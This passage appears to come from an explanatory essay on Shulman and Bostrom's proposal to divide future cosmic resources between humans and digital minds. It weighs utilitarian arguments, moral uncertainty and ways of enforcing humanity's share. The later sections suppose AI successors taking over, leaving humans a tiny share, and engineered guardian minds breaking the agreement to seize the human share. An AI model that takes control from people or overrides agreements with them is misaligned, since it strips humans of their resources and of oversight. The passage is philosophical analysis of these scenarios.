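Some people would lose nearly everything they want from the future by accepting this split. Someone who wants as many flourishing humans as possible, on as many worlds as possible, values each additional star as much as the last, so the split gives her a ten-thousandth of what she hoped for. She could recover some of the loss only if she came to value the digital minds' lives too.

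The utilitarian case depends on the successors being super-beneficiaries. If they feel nothing and create nobody who does, the split is worth at most 0.01 per cent of the best future, because only the human share contains anything valuable. If their share is full of suffering, the split could be worse than an empty universe.

Pleasant lives might also fall far short of the best ones. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures*, partly in essays written with Fin Moorhouse, that a future most people would call wonderful could still miss most of the achievable value because of a single moral mistake. Such a loss is most likely on views that count every extra star equally, since nearly all resources must then go to the right use. On views where value levels off as resources grow, a good enough future is much easier to reach. MacAskill also hopes that people with different values could bargain for a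 future that each considers nearly the best possible, but he warns that threats could destroy much of the gain.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the split could also insure against moral error, but a policy of maximising expected value doesn't support dividing resources this way. Suppose a successor is 60 per cent sure that digital lives are worth ten times as much as human ones per unit of energy, and 40 per cent sure that they are worth nothing. Each star given to digital minds is then expected to do six times as much good as a star given to humans. This ratio is the same for every star, so the policy would give humans nothing. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to this conclusion, but they find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing people. That means allocating some resources according to each serious moral view, rather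 than simply averaging the views.

### Who would protect humanity's share?

Shulman and Bostrom think a good division would be harder to keep than to describe. Ordinary ideas of fairness could undo it even if no one were hostile. If a million digital minds doubled every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 months. An equal basic income would then fall below what a human needs to stay alive. Dividing income by how much each recipient would benefit would leave humans with even less, because the money that kept a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. With equal votes, the digital majority would also control taxes and property law.

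Limits on copying would help, but they would restrict a freedom that most people want for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely intervene, perhaps by setting quotas or requiring parents to put up enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their copies. Similar rules for digital minds would therefore not be mere prejudice. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) likewise say that current human norms won't always suit minds with a different nature.

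Shulman and Bostrom also accept that minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They therefore can't justify humanity's share by giving biological minds a higher status. Instead they compare humans to minorities that societies support at some expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Such support can fail, though. People protected northern white rhinos, but by 2018 poaching had reduced the subspecies to two females.

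To enforce the division, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and who design later generations to want the same. They consider whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent. Many people would object to parents who altered embryos to make their children obedient. But a child would have had some character without her parents' interference, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflicted with the ones her parents chose, while a digital mind might not. Shulman and Bostrom think a mild preference for respecting humans, which left the mind free to live its own life, would be easier to defend.

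The plan suits a careful handover, because it requires humans to create the guardians before they lose control of AI design. After a takeover, a small motivation to keep people alive wouldn't secure them 0.01 per cent of resources. That is at least 100,000 times the share that might keep them alive, which is a billionth or less. Greenblatt gives a more encouraging 30 per cent chance that successors would give up more than a thousandth of their resources to keep humans alive, but even those successors might see no reason to give the survivors 410,000 galaxies.

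Guardians devoted to total wellbeing would always have a reason to break the agreement. Taking back the human share would raise their total by only about 0.01 per cent, but that could mean an immense number of happy lives, and humans couldn't stop them. They would keep the agreement only if they valued the agreement itself, or the particular people it protected, more than those extra lives. They would have much less reason to take Earth, at least once their early expansion was over, because its share of the starlight would add almost nothing. People negotiating a handover might therefore be safer asking for less, though someone who valued resources on the logarithmic scale would give up most of the larger share's value.
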